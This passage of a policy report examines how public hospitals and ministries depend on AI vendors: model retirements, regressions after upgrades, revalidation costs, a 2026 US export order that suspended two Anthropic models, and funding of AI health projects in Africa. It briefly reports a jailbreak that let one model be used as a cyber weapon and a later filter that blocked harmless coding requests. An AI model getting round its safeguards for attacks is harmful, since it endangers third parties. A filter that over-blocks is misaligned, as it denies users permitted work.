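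The hospital can at least send a report that an engineer could use, with the exact model version, the full prompt, the Hausa text and a translation, the relevant guideline, and the number of failures in 50 attempts. A joint report from several hospitals or ministries would carry more weight. The problem comes mainly from relying on a vendor rather than from the vendor being foreign, since moving its headquarters to Nigeria would not by itself improve the model's Hausa. But a company that sold mostly to Nigerians would have a stronger reason to fix the fault.

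### Aliases, fixed versions and notice

Some customers get a new model without choosing it because they use an *alias*, a model name that the vendor can point to a different version. Google, for example, moves its "latest" aliases to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Customers can avoid this by pinning a specific version, which keeps working until the vendor retires it. Vendors announce retirements in advance, a step usually called *deprecation*.

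| Vendor | Usual notice | Shorter notice | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 for specialised models | As little as 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | None stated | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, usually 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | 30 days for previews; less in a security emergency | Automatic upgrade or failure, depending on the contract and settings |
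| Google | Date announced once the next stable version is out | 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail |

Vendors can retire a model with less notice than a customer expects. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, which Penda used in Nairobi, and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. Its published schedule gives no reason. In an older copy of *Model Deprecations*, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice, with a footnote to that figure. In the current version, *Model deprecations*, it promises 60 days but also lists earliest retirement dates, which for the newest models are a year after release.

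Vendors' retirement dates have already affected a model version that a government used. DSIT's 2025 entry for GOV.UK Chat listed Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic retired from its own service on 15 June 2026 after 62 days' notice. GOV.UK Chat had opened to users of the government's app only the month before. The chatbot runs on Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon sets its own retirement dates, so DSIT may have had longer to replace the model. It may also have already moved to a newer one.

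Microsoft does not grant extensions when it retires a model. In March 2026, it retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved customers on its standard regional service to GPT-5.1. That service had not offered GPT-5.1 before, so a public body that had to keep its data in one region could not have tried the new model there beforehand on the same terms. Customers can opt out of automatic upgrades, but their service then stops on the retirement date. Even in Microsoft's cloud for the US government, the old and new versions typically overlap for only 30 days.

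In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied changes to public code on the code-sharing site GitHub and estimates that 82 per cent of moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The share was 79 to 97 per cent for Anthropic models withdrawn with 60 to 76 days' notice, but only 14 per cent for an OpenAI service withdrawn with a year's notice. Teams leaving that service had to rewrite code, which may also have encouraged them to plan ahead.

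Some failures were hard to notice. One application for identifying dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time after its model was no longer available. These failures occurred in public code projects, and a ministry with a support contract might do better. But Kim found that popular projects were no more punctual than obscure ones.

### When an upgrade undoes the repair

Suppose the hospital adds a worked example about tuberculosis to its prompt, and the chatbot then answers correctly in all 50 attempts. A few months later, the vendor retires the model. The new model may respond differently to the same prompt, so the fix could stop working even though the hospital has changed nothing.

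An upgrade can make existing prompts less reliable. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search tool whose makers had refined their prompts until GPT-4-32k passed their tests reliably. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98 per cent of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3 per cent. The effect of an upgrade also depends on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a move from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused losses in 4.8 per cent of cases with one prompt and 11.5 per cent with another.

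*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the June version followed instructions to work step by step less often. The older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task.

Current models still get better at some questions and worse at others when they are updated. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 difficult questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. Even where the average score rose, the newer model was reliably worse on 4.4 to 8.3 per cent of the questions. On the general knowledge test, GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4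 by 2.3 points overall but did 3.2 points worse on the 57 medical questions. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-5.5 on those questions. The medical figures are rough because there were so few questions, but an overall score could hide a loss in the subject a hospital cares about.

There is no reliable shortcut for finding the answers that will break. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs in models' outputs and found none that worked generally. The hospital therefore has to run its tests again. *RADE* (2026) recommends using both a permanent set of questions and a fresh one, and measuring how often the new version acts differently:

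*D* = number of questions with a different outcome ÷ number of questions

An outcome here is a type of action, such as answering, refusing or referring the patient to a nurse. If 20 of 500 outcomes change, *D* is 4 per cent and staff have 20 cases to inspect. But *D* does not count changes in what an answer says, such as from "six months" to "two months", so someone who knows the guidelines still has to mark the answers.

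Marking the new model's answers takes up much of the notice period. In the earlier example, a hospital needed about 780 paired questions per language to detect a rise in errors from 4 to 6 per cent. If the hospital has already marked the old model's answers, one doctor would need 195 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work, to mark the new ones in three languages at five minutes each. A 60-day notice leaves less than four weeks for everything else, and a 30-day overlap is too short for one doctor to finish the marking.

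The upgrade can also break the test procedure. Gabriel and colleagues set their models' *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are, to zero so that others could repeat the study exactly. Anthropic's newer models reject that setting. OpenAI scheduled its testing service to close on 30 November 2026, so customers who kept their tests there had to move them.

Independent local evidence also becomes outdated when a vendor retires the models tested. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 locally written cases. OpenAI is due to shut down two of the models, o3 and GPT-4.1, within six months of the paper's publication in July. A ministry could reuse the cases, but it would have to find doctors to mark the new models' answers.

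A pinned model's behaviour may still change before its retirement date. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that one dated version of GPT-4o gave very different results in May and June 2026, and attributes the difference to an unannounced update. The evidence is one experiment with eight runs in each month, and the researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed, if anything. A hospital could check for such changes at little expense by asking its model the same few questions every week.

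### The case for upgrading

Updates often fix more errors than they introduce. *The performance of ChatGPT and other large language models on multiple‐choice questions* combined many studies of biomedical exam questions and found that average accuracy rose from 59 per cent for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to 82 per cent for GPT-4 and 90 per cent for GPT-4o and o1. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by similar amounts across the branches of neurology, although progress between two versions of Gemini was uneven. Xu and Wu's results were more evenly split, with 255 reliable improvements and 202 reliable losses across their comparisons. They chose tests that were still hard for the models, so performance on everyday questions may change less.

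Upgrades can also help people who use less common languages. In *HealMed*, GPT-4o refused to answer 1.5 per cent of open questions in Swahili and 2 per cent in Zulu, but none in English. GPT-5.4 refused none in any of the three languages. A clinic that had stayed with GPT-4o to protect its own fixes would still be leaving some questions in Swahili and Zulu unanswered.

A public body that runs its own copy of a model can keep it for as long as it likes, but the model's faults remain until someone retrains or replaces it. The small models in the Hausa study, for example, will go on giving dangerous advice until then. Microsoft patches security holes in the software around its hosted models without altering their answers, whereas a hospital that runs a model on its own machines has to install such patches itself. If the hospital's only engineer leaves, known holes could stay unpatched for years.

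The hospital would probably do best to pin its version and start testing the successor when it comes out, without waiting for a retirement notice. It should run the tuberculosis question with and without the worked example. If the new model answers correctly without the example, staff can remove it and have one less repair to maintain.

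## What happens when a model is withdrawn, or a public body wants to leave?

When a vendor retires a model on schedule, its customers know the date in advance. But in June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models within hours, and their customers had no warning.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it to defend against cyberattacks.

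At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This included its own foreign employees. The legal definition of "foreign person" also covers organisations incorporated outside the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

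*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a *jailbreak*, a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a separate worry, about Chinese access to Mythos.

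Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The company had seen it reveal a few known, minor software flaws that other public models could also find. In later tests, every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in restoring access, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The tests do not address the worry about China.

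On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and had promised the government earlier access to future models for testing.

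Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July and was to return to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. The new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often than before, and Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests. Anthropic notified users when this happened, but a customer that had tested only Fable 5 would have needed to test Opus 4.8 as well.

### An export that never leaves the building

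Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence and takes effect at once. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Unlike an exported chip, which leaves the country, Fable 5 stays on the vendor's or host's machines while users abroad send it questions and receive answers.

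Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face, but wrote that nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. American export law had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of online software. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the law to remote access.

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and the Harvard Law Review essay then called its legal basis "novel and uncertain". Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners from every country. The department's rules also treat the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but it had earlier decided that potential access alone was not a release. The government could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its replies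 to enormous numbers of questions. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

A vendor has to obey such an order before any court rules on it. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that ordinary continuity plans had not allowed for this, because they are written for failures that the supplier can fix. Anthropic's machines were working, and no customer's contract could have let the company ignore the order. Buying through a cloud host did not help, because Anthropic had to comply and the hosts lost the models at the same moment.

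### What public bodies abroad lost

There is little documented harm to public services. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Al Carns, a British Labour MP, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting Fable 5, but he did not name any. The model had been on general release for only three days, so few public bodies could have had a working service that depended on it. The order did not affect the older version of Claude that DSIT had listed for GOV.UK Chat.

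The clearest effects were on security agencies that wanted to study the new models. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Anthropic offered access in late May to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA began testing about three months later, without the newer Mythos 5.1. The US order contributed to the delay, but the two sides also spent months negotiating the terms.

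Britain's AI Security Institute was not offered Mythos 5.1 either, and officials suspected that the US government was involved, according to Dacombe's *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (2026). *Locked in*, by the British think tank IPPR, states that the United States had asked AI companies to hold back new models from the institute. By December, however, the institute had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2.

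Earlier in the year, within a month of the order against Anthropic, the US government had also delayed the release of a set of new OpenAI models by 12 days. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* reports that British organisations then received them on the same day as everyone else. A delayed release doesn't interrupt any existing service, so it matters much less to a clinic than losing a model it already uses.

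The legal scholar Théodore Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* against reading the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The facts mostly support him, because the order cut off Americans too and seems to have been aimed at one company. Foreign customers were still worse off than American ones, because the first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American and a foreign ministry had no vote in the country whose government was deciding. A ministry with a domestic vendor could also lose a model to a government order, but the order would come from its own government.

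### Governments react

France's president, Emmanuel Macron, raised the matter with President Trump at the G7 summit in Evian the following week. He called it a "good thing" that the United States recognised the dangers of advanced models, but described its response as "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI firms could lose value if access to their products was switched on and off, and said France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that he also discussed with the other leaders a system of "trusted partners" who could keep using the best models.

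Britain asked Washington for an exemption and did not get one, according to The Next Web. In August the Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of how losing the leading models would harm the country, according to a Financial Times report cited in Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone's Problem* (2026).

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated how a rise in the price of foreign AI, though not a cut-off, would affect Britain. The IMF calculates that if foreign AI became 25 per cent more expensive, British output after five years would be about £82 billion a year lower than otherwise. A domestic alternative that was 90 per cent as effective would recover about £40 billion of that.

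The loss is so large partly because of an assumption about savings. The IMF sets the cost saving from AI at 27 per cent, so a task that costs £100 by hand costs £73 with AI. A 25 per cent mark-up removes about two-thirds of the saving:

£73 × 1.25 = £91

At a mark-up of 40 per cent the task would cost £102, and firms would have no reason to use AI for it. The IMF also reports that the cost of using AI models has been falling by roughly 90 per cent a year. If vendors passed most of that saving on, it would soon offset a 25 per cent price rise. The IMF calls the risk speculative, and its figure covers the whole economy, so it is little help in estimating what losing a chatbot would cost a hospital.

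### Chokepoints and satellites

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to run through a few hubs because that is efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off, which they call the *chokepoint effect*, or watch what passes through, which they call the *panopticon effect*. One of their examples is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. American investigators gained access to its data after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 Western pressure led it to disconnect Iranian banks.

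Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where a few models and the cloud services that run them form the hub. They describe the June order as a chokepoint closing. The theory fits the order's effects better than its motive, because Farrell and Newman were writing about coercion between states, and the US government apparently wanted nothing from the foreign users it cut off. The panopticon effect is harder to show. To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse to the US government. That is much less than handing over a ministry's questions, but it gives the US government more information than other governments have about how people use the models.

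The theory also predicts that states will look for alternatives to foreign systems, as they did with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises of access are even less credible for AI, because the models belong to companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

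The comparison makes a national alternative look more achievable than it is. A navigation system that gives accurate positions will still be useful in ten years if its owner replaces worn-out satellites, but a country that matched today's best AI model would have to spend far more each year to keep up. The comparison does hold for how people use the satellites. An ordinary phone can use signals from several systems at once, so its owner hardly notices if one fails. A public body could get similar protection from a second model that it has already tested, as long as no single government can switch off both.

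### The prosecutor's email

Earlier American sanctions had affected the use of office software at an international public body. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

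Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. This version and the other can both be true, because the other concerns one person's account rather than services to the whole institution. Microsoft's statement did not make clear whether the company or the court had decided to disconnect him.

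Either way, the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his official email because of American sanctions, although neither he nor the court was American. That October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German state.

### What moves to a new vendor

A public body that chooses to leave its vendor can prepare for the change, which Anthropic's customers could not do. For example, the Nigerian hospital with the Hausa chatbot might tire of waiting for its vendor to fix the tuberculosis fault and decide to switch to a rival's model.

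The hospital should begin by finding every place where it uses the old model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's June advice to customers, recommends checking model names, aliases and the rules that send requests elsewhere when a model is unavailable. It also warns of indirect use. The hospital's appointment software, for instance, might call the same model without the staff knowing.

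| What the hospital has | Does it move? | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and other documents | Yes | Reprocess them for the new search system, if that changes too |
| Test questions and marked answers | Yes | Run them again |
| Logs of patients' questions | Only if the hospital has its own copy | Export them before closing the account |
| Instructions and worked examples | The text does, but its effect may change | Retest and rewrite |
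| A fine-tuned version of the model | No | Train a new one, if the new vendor allows it |
| Connections to records and booking tools | Partly | Adapt them to the new vendor's format and test each action |
| Staff's knowledge of the model's mistakes | No | Retrain staff on the new model's mistakes |

The documents need reprocessing because searching by meaning relies on a smaller model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, and numbers from one model can't be used with another. If GOV.UK Chat changed this smaller model, it would have to convert all of its roughly 700,000 passages again, though the work is mostly automatic.

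Staff knowledge of the old model's errors is easier to overlook. If the new model is better with drug names but worse with doses, a nurse who learned to double-check names may keep doing so and miss the dosing errors.

### Testing the replacement

*Revalidation* means repeating the checks that justified using a system in the first place. It may take more work than an ordinary upgrade, because models from different vendors are likely to fail on different questions. The earlier upgrade example needed 780 questions to detect a rise in errors of two percentage points, on the assumption that the old and new versions differed in only 4 per cent of cases. If a rival's model introduces errors in 6 per cent of cases and corrects them in 4 per cent, the rise is the same but the two models differ in 10 per cent. The hospital then needs about 1,950 questions:

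7.85 × (0.10 − 0.02²) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,950

Marking the new model's answers would take about 163 hours for each language, at five minutes an answer. A hospital that chooses to leave can spread this work over several months. If it has just lost its model, it might have to close the chatbot in the meantime or use a replacement nobody has checked. Most of the teams Kim studied on GitHub moved only after the old model had shut down.

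The next step is *parallel running*, in which both models receive the same real questions but patients see only the old model's answers. This can reveal problems that a set of test questions misses, such as slow replies at busy times. If the chatbot can book appointments or change records, engineers must prevent the new model from doing so during the trial, or patients could get two bookings.

How long this should last depends on how rare the worst mistakes are. Suppose the new model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 questions. A chatbot that gets 200 questions a day would have to run for about 150 days to have a 95 per cent chance of giving at least one such answer. Few hospitals would wait that long, so it makes sense to switch a small share of patients first and have nurses read the answers they get. The hospital should also keep its account with the old vendor open for a while in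 case it has to go back.

Paying for two models at once need not cost much. If each request cost two cents, a month of double running at Penda's rate of 8,000 requests a day would cost about $4,800:

8,000 × 30 × $0.02 = $4,800

The doctors' time would probably cost more. Once the move is complete, the hospital should keep a record of which model answered patients on which dates, because someone may complain about advice long after the hospital has stopped using the model that gave it.

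### Working without the model

A second model does not help if the internet connection fails or an order covers both vendors. The hospital therefore also needs a *manual fallback*, a way to provide the service without AI. A fallback is easiest to provide where the model only assists. If AI Consult stopped working, Penda's clinicians could keep seeing patients, though they would presumably make more of the mistakes it had been catching. Users of GOV.UK Chat could still read the official pages.

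A public body is in a much worse position if it has used the model to replace staff. Suppose a benefits office's chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day. At five minutes each, people would need about 83 hours to answer them, the work of 11 full-time staff. An office that had moved those staff elsewhere might have a fallback plan, but it would not have the people to carry it out. It could test the plan by turning the chatbot off for an afternoon and measuring how long the queue became.

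### Is a model easier to replace than a records system?

Changing vendors is usually easy in one respect, because the hospital does not have to convert its patient records. A language model does not by itself retain information about patients. The software sends whatever the model needs with each request, and the patients' histories stay in the hospital's own database. The hospital can also send the same request to two vendors and compare the answers before switching.

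A records system contains the patient history itself. When Ghana's ministry lost LHIMS, doctors lost patients' earlier test results, which would not have happened if the ministry had lost only a model that summarised them. To replace a records system, staff must convert old entries to a new format, reconnect laboratories and pharmacies, and learn new screens while patients wait. Running two systems side by side is also difficult, because every new entry has to go into both. Email is much simpler to move, yet the German state of Schleswig-Holstein needed about six months in 2025 to take more than 40,000 mailboxes, holding over 100 million emails and calendar entries, off Microsoft's system.

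This advantage shrinks as vendors add services that store a customer's documents, remember past conversations, run its tests and operate agents that carry out whole tasks. Each service saves a small public body some engineering but leaves more of its records and working methods with the vendor. If the hospital let its chatbot vendor keep the only history of what each patient had asked, it would have to move those records too when it left.

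## Are AI projects in clinics and farm advice built to outlast their sponsors?

Most AI projects in clinics and farm services are too new to have lost a sponsor. Whether they can outlast one depends on who pays for them, who runs them and whether they have done enough good for somebody else to take them on. The Gates Foundation pays for a large share. *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it will spend at least $1 billion over two years on AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that savings from AI could not make up for the billions that governments had cut from global health.

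### Two studies in Nairobi

AI Consult, the tool that checks clinicians' notes at Penda Health, has been through two large studies. One, by Korom and colleagues, who worked for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to use the tool. For the rest, it ran the software in "shadow mode", which logged the model's advice without showing it to anyone.

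In this OpenAI-funded study, treatment errors fell by 13 per cent, or one fewer error in about every 14 visits. The doctors who rated the visits often disagreed about what counted as an error, but they did not know which group each visit came from, so their disagreements should not have favoured either group.

This result depended on more than the model. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 per cent lower with the tool, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how often they left a serious warning unresolved. Over the next seven weeks, the reduction reached 13 per cent. A ministry that kept paying for the model but dismissed the coaches might lose much of the benefit.

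The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether patients did better. The randomised trial ran in all 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and included 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for it and PATH, a Seattle health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda.

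The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others.

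The tool looks slightly harmful in those raw figures, which don't account for differences between the groups. One clinic supplied 23 per cent of the patients in the first group and under 9 per cent in the second. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures to one more. The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, but not a small improvement. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

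The trial may also have understated what the tool can do. It began four days after the first study ended, with a new random split, so some clinicians in the comparison group had presumably just spent weeks using the tool and may have remembered what they learned from it.

Other results were mixed. Reviewers of 2,000 visits found better notes and more appropriate treatment plans in the group with the tool, but the trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics or managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. The family doctors also checked 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings, rating 92 per cent definitely or mostly safe and 4 per cent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases.

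Penda kept using AI Consult after the trial. In July 2026, NPR reported that a Nairobi clinician had heard a murmur in an infant's heart a few months earlier. She credited the tool with helping her catch a heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

### Plans for a thousand clinics

OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) announced in January that the Gates Foundation and OpenAI would commit $50 million in money, technology and technical support, with the goal of bringing AI tools to 1,000 African clinics by 2028. According to GeekWire, the sum is "up to" $50 million, and the tools will help with patient intake, triage, referrals and medical information in local languages. The programme starts in Rwanda. Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026) reports that Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria are to follow.

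Six months later, the project was still mostly a plan. allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026), a reprint from Rwanda's New Times, described a pilot and the target for 2028 but named no clinic already using the tools.

Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic is also at an early stage. The health part of the memorandum covers the health ministry's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its work against malaria and deaths in childbirth. Anthropic writes of "local autonomy over how new technologies are introduced", and *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, promises "strong country ownership". Neither describes a clinical service already running. The most concrete parts of the agreement are those for teachers and government developers.

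Rwanda has some independent help in choosing between vendors. PATH's *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* describes a test of several companies' models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, on health questions in Kinyarwanda. The health workers don't see the answers, so a bad one can't harm a patient. The Gates Foundation has pledged up to $7.5 million over three years for an AI Scaling Hub in Rwanda, which is meant to help promising tools spread.

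Farm advice gets a smaller share of the Gates Foundation's $200 million partnership with Anthropic than health does. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* reports that the largest part will go to health in poorer countries. Quartz (2026) reports that the partnership also covers tools to raise the productivity of smallholder farms.

Farmer.Chat is further along. Digital Green, a non-profit that began in India, built the chatbot to answer farmers' questions from a library of agricultural advice, with a commercial language model writing the replies. In 2024 its developers reported that it had answered more than 300,000 questions from over 15,000 farmers in four countries, or about 20 each. These figures are two years old and measure only how much farmers used the service, not whether their harvests improved.

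### The same questions for each health project

The table compares the three health projects. "Not announced" means that the partners' public announcements do not cover the point, though any unpublished agreements may.

| Question | AI Consult at Penda | Horizon 1000 | Rwanda and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays after the grant? | Probably Penda, from fees and insurance; no public commitment | Not announced | Not announced beyond the three years |
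| Who holds the logs and test data? | Penda; researchers will release trial data without names | Not announced | Not announced |
| Who can change the model? | OpenAI; Penda can rewrite the prompt or use another model | Not announced | Anthropic; control of any health tool not announced |
| Who may publish an evaluation? | The trial team did, without OpenAI's involvement | Not announced, though OpenAI promises to learn "openly" | Not announced |
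| What do staff do if it stops? | Work in the same records system without the advice | Not announced | Not announced |

Penda's tool is unusually open to inspection. Agweyu and colleagues have published its full prompt and promise to release the clinicians' notes and the model's replies, without patients' names, within a year of publication. Anyone with a suitable agreement can rent a working copy for testing, at $700 to set up and up to $500 a month. A health ministry could try the tool for three months for up to $2,200 before deciding whether to adopt it.

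The test copy will be available for up to three years, but OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o, the model used in the trial, in January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the trial with the same model. Penda can replace GPT-4o, and the new model may well be better, but the trial's safety results won't automatically apply to it. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so it is unlikely to check the replacement. Penda could do much of this checking by running the new model in shadow mode on real visits.

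The records system may be harder to replace than the model. It belongs to the company EasyClinic, which also built the connection to OpenAI and the part of the screen that shows the warnings. A public hospital that wanted the whole package would have to negotiate with both Penda and EasyClinic.

Penda also has an income that most public clinics lack. In the first study, insurance covered 56 per cent of visits and the rest were paid for in cash. If a donor leaves, Penda can use this income to pay OpenAI, whereas a clinic that treats people for free would have to persuade its ministry to pay.

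### How far the older record applies

These projects are funded in much the same way as earlier health information systems were. Donors and vendors have promised support for two or three years, and none of the announcements names a public budget that will take over. Adegoke (2026), in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, points out that Horizon 1000 launched about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID. A private foundation is not subject to elections, but a country that depends on one foundation for most of its AI projects could lose support for most of them if the foundation changed its priorities.

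Rwanda could also end up with too many separate projects, as Uganda did. Rwanda already has one programme with OpenAI, another with Anthropic and a hub for further tools. Having two vendors would make it easier to compare them and switch. But if each vendor builds its own tool with its own data format, the ministry will have to maintain both or abandon one.

The price of using a model is an important difference from older systems. In the Nairobi trial the model cost four cents per patient. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so at that price the annual bill for all 16 clinics would be:

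400,000 × $0.04 = $16,000

That is about $1,000 per clinic, and the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling quickly. Horizon 1000's budget is up to $50,000 per clinic over roughly three years. If its tools cost about as much to run as Penda's, most of the budget will have to go to other things, such as computers, training and technical support. Those costs fall much more slowly, and ministries struggled to cover them when earlier donors left.

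The tool may save money. Agweyu and colleagues found that antibiotic spending was 15 cents lower per patient in the group with the tool, a saving larger than the cost of the model, but they warn that this leaves out the full cost of running the system. At Penda, the saving probably goes to patients and insurers, while Penda pays for the model. A ministry that supplied free medicines would get the saving itself, so it would have a better reason than Penda to keep the tool.

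Unlike most of the older systems, an AI service also costs more as use grows, because the vendor charges for every request to the model. Adding one more clinic's figures to a national statistics database costs little. If 1,000 clinics were each as busy as Penda's, the AI bill would come to $1 million a year. Most rural clinics see fewer patients, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still exceed a budget set a year in advance if use grew faster than expected. A much smaller unpaid hosting bill took Ghana's health statistics offline.

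Making answers cheaper does not settle who will pay for farm advice. A chatbot's advice is more personal than a market price, so it is a little harder to share with the whole village, but farmers have little reason to subscribe if they can ask a neighbour or a general chatbot for free. Even if Farmer.Chat's cost per question fell to almost nothing, Digital Green would still need money for agronomists to keep the advice up to date.

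The largest difference is what happens when nobody maintains the system. Mozambique's old health database kept running, errors included, after its foreign author left, and some national statistics systems stayed online in 2025 without their technical teams. An AI service that uses a vendor's model will instead stop or change when the vendor retires the model.

The older record is therefore a good guide to the risks from short grants, missing budgets and departing staff. It probably overstates how hard it is to move AI services between suppliers, since a ministry can replace a model more easily than a records system. But it also understates how risky neglect will be.

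### The case for going ahead

Waiting for a guaranteed budget would also do harm. At a meeting in Rwanda in July 2026, Bill Gates argued that bringing AI to Africa only after richer countries had benefited would widen the gap in health, according to allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026). His foundation is paying for the rollout, but the shortage of doctors he wants to address is real. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In poorer countries, 60 per cent of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital, so helping staff there make better decisions could save lives.

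A tool can be worth having even if it does not last. Suppose a clinic with 25,000 visits a year used AI Consult for the three years of a grant, and the first study's results held. It would avoid about 1,800 treatment errors a year:

25,000 ÷ 13.9 ≈ 1,800

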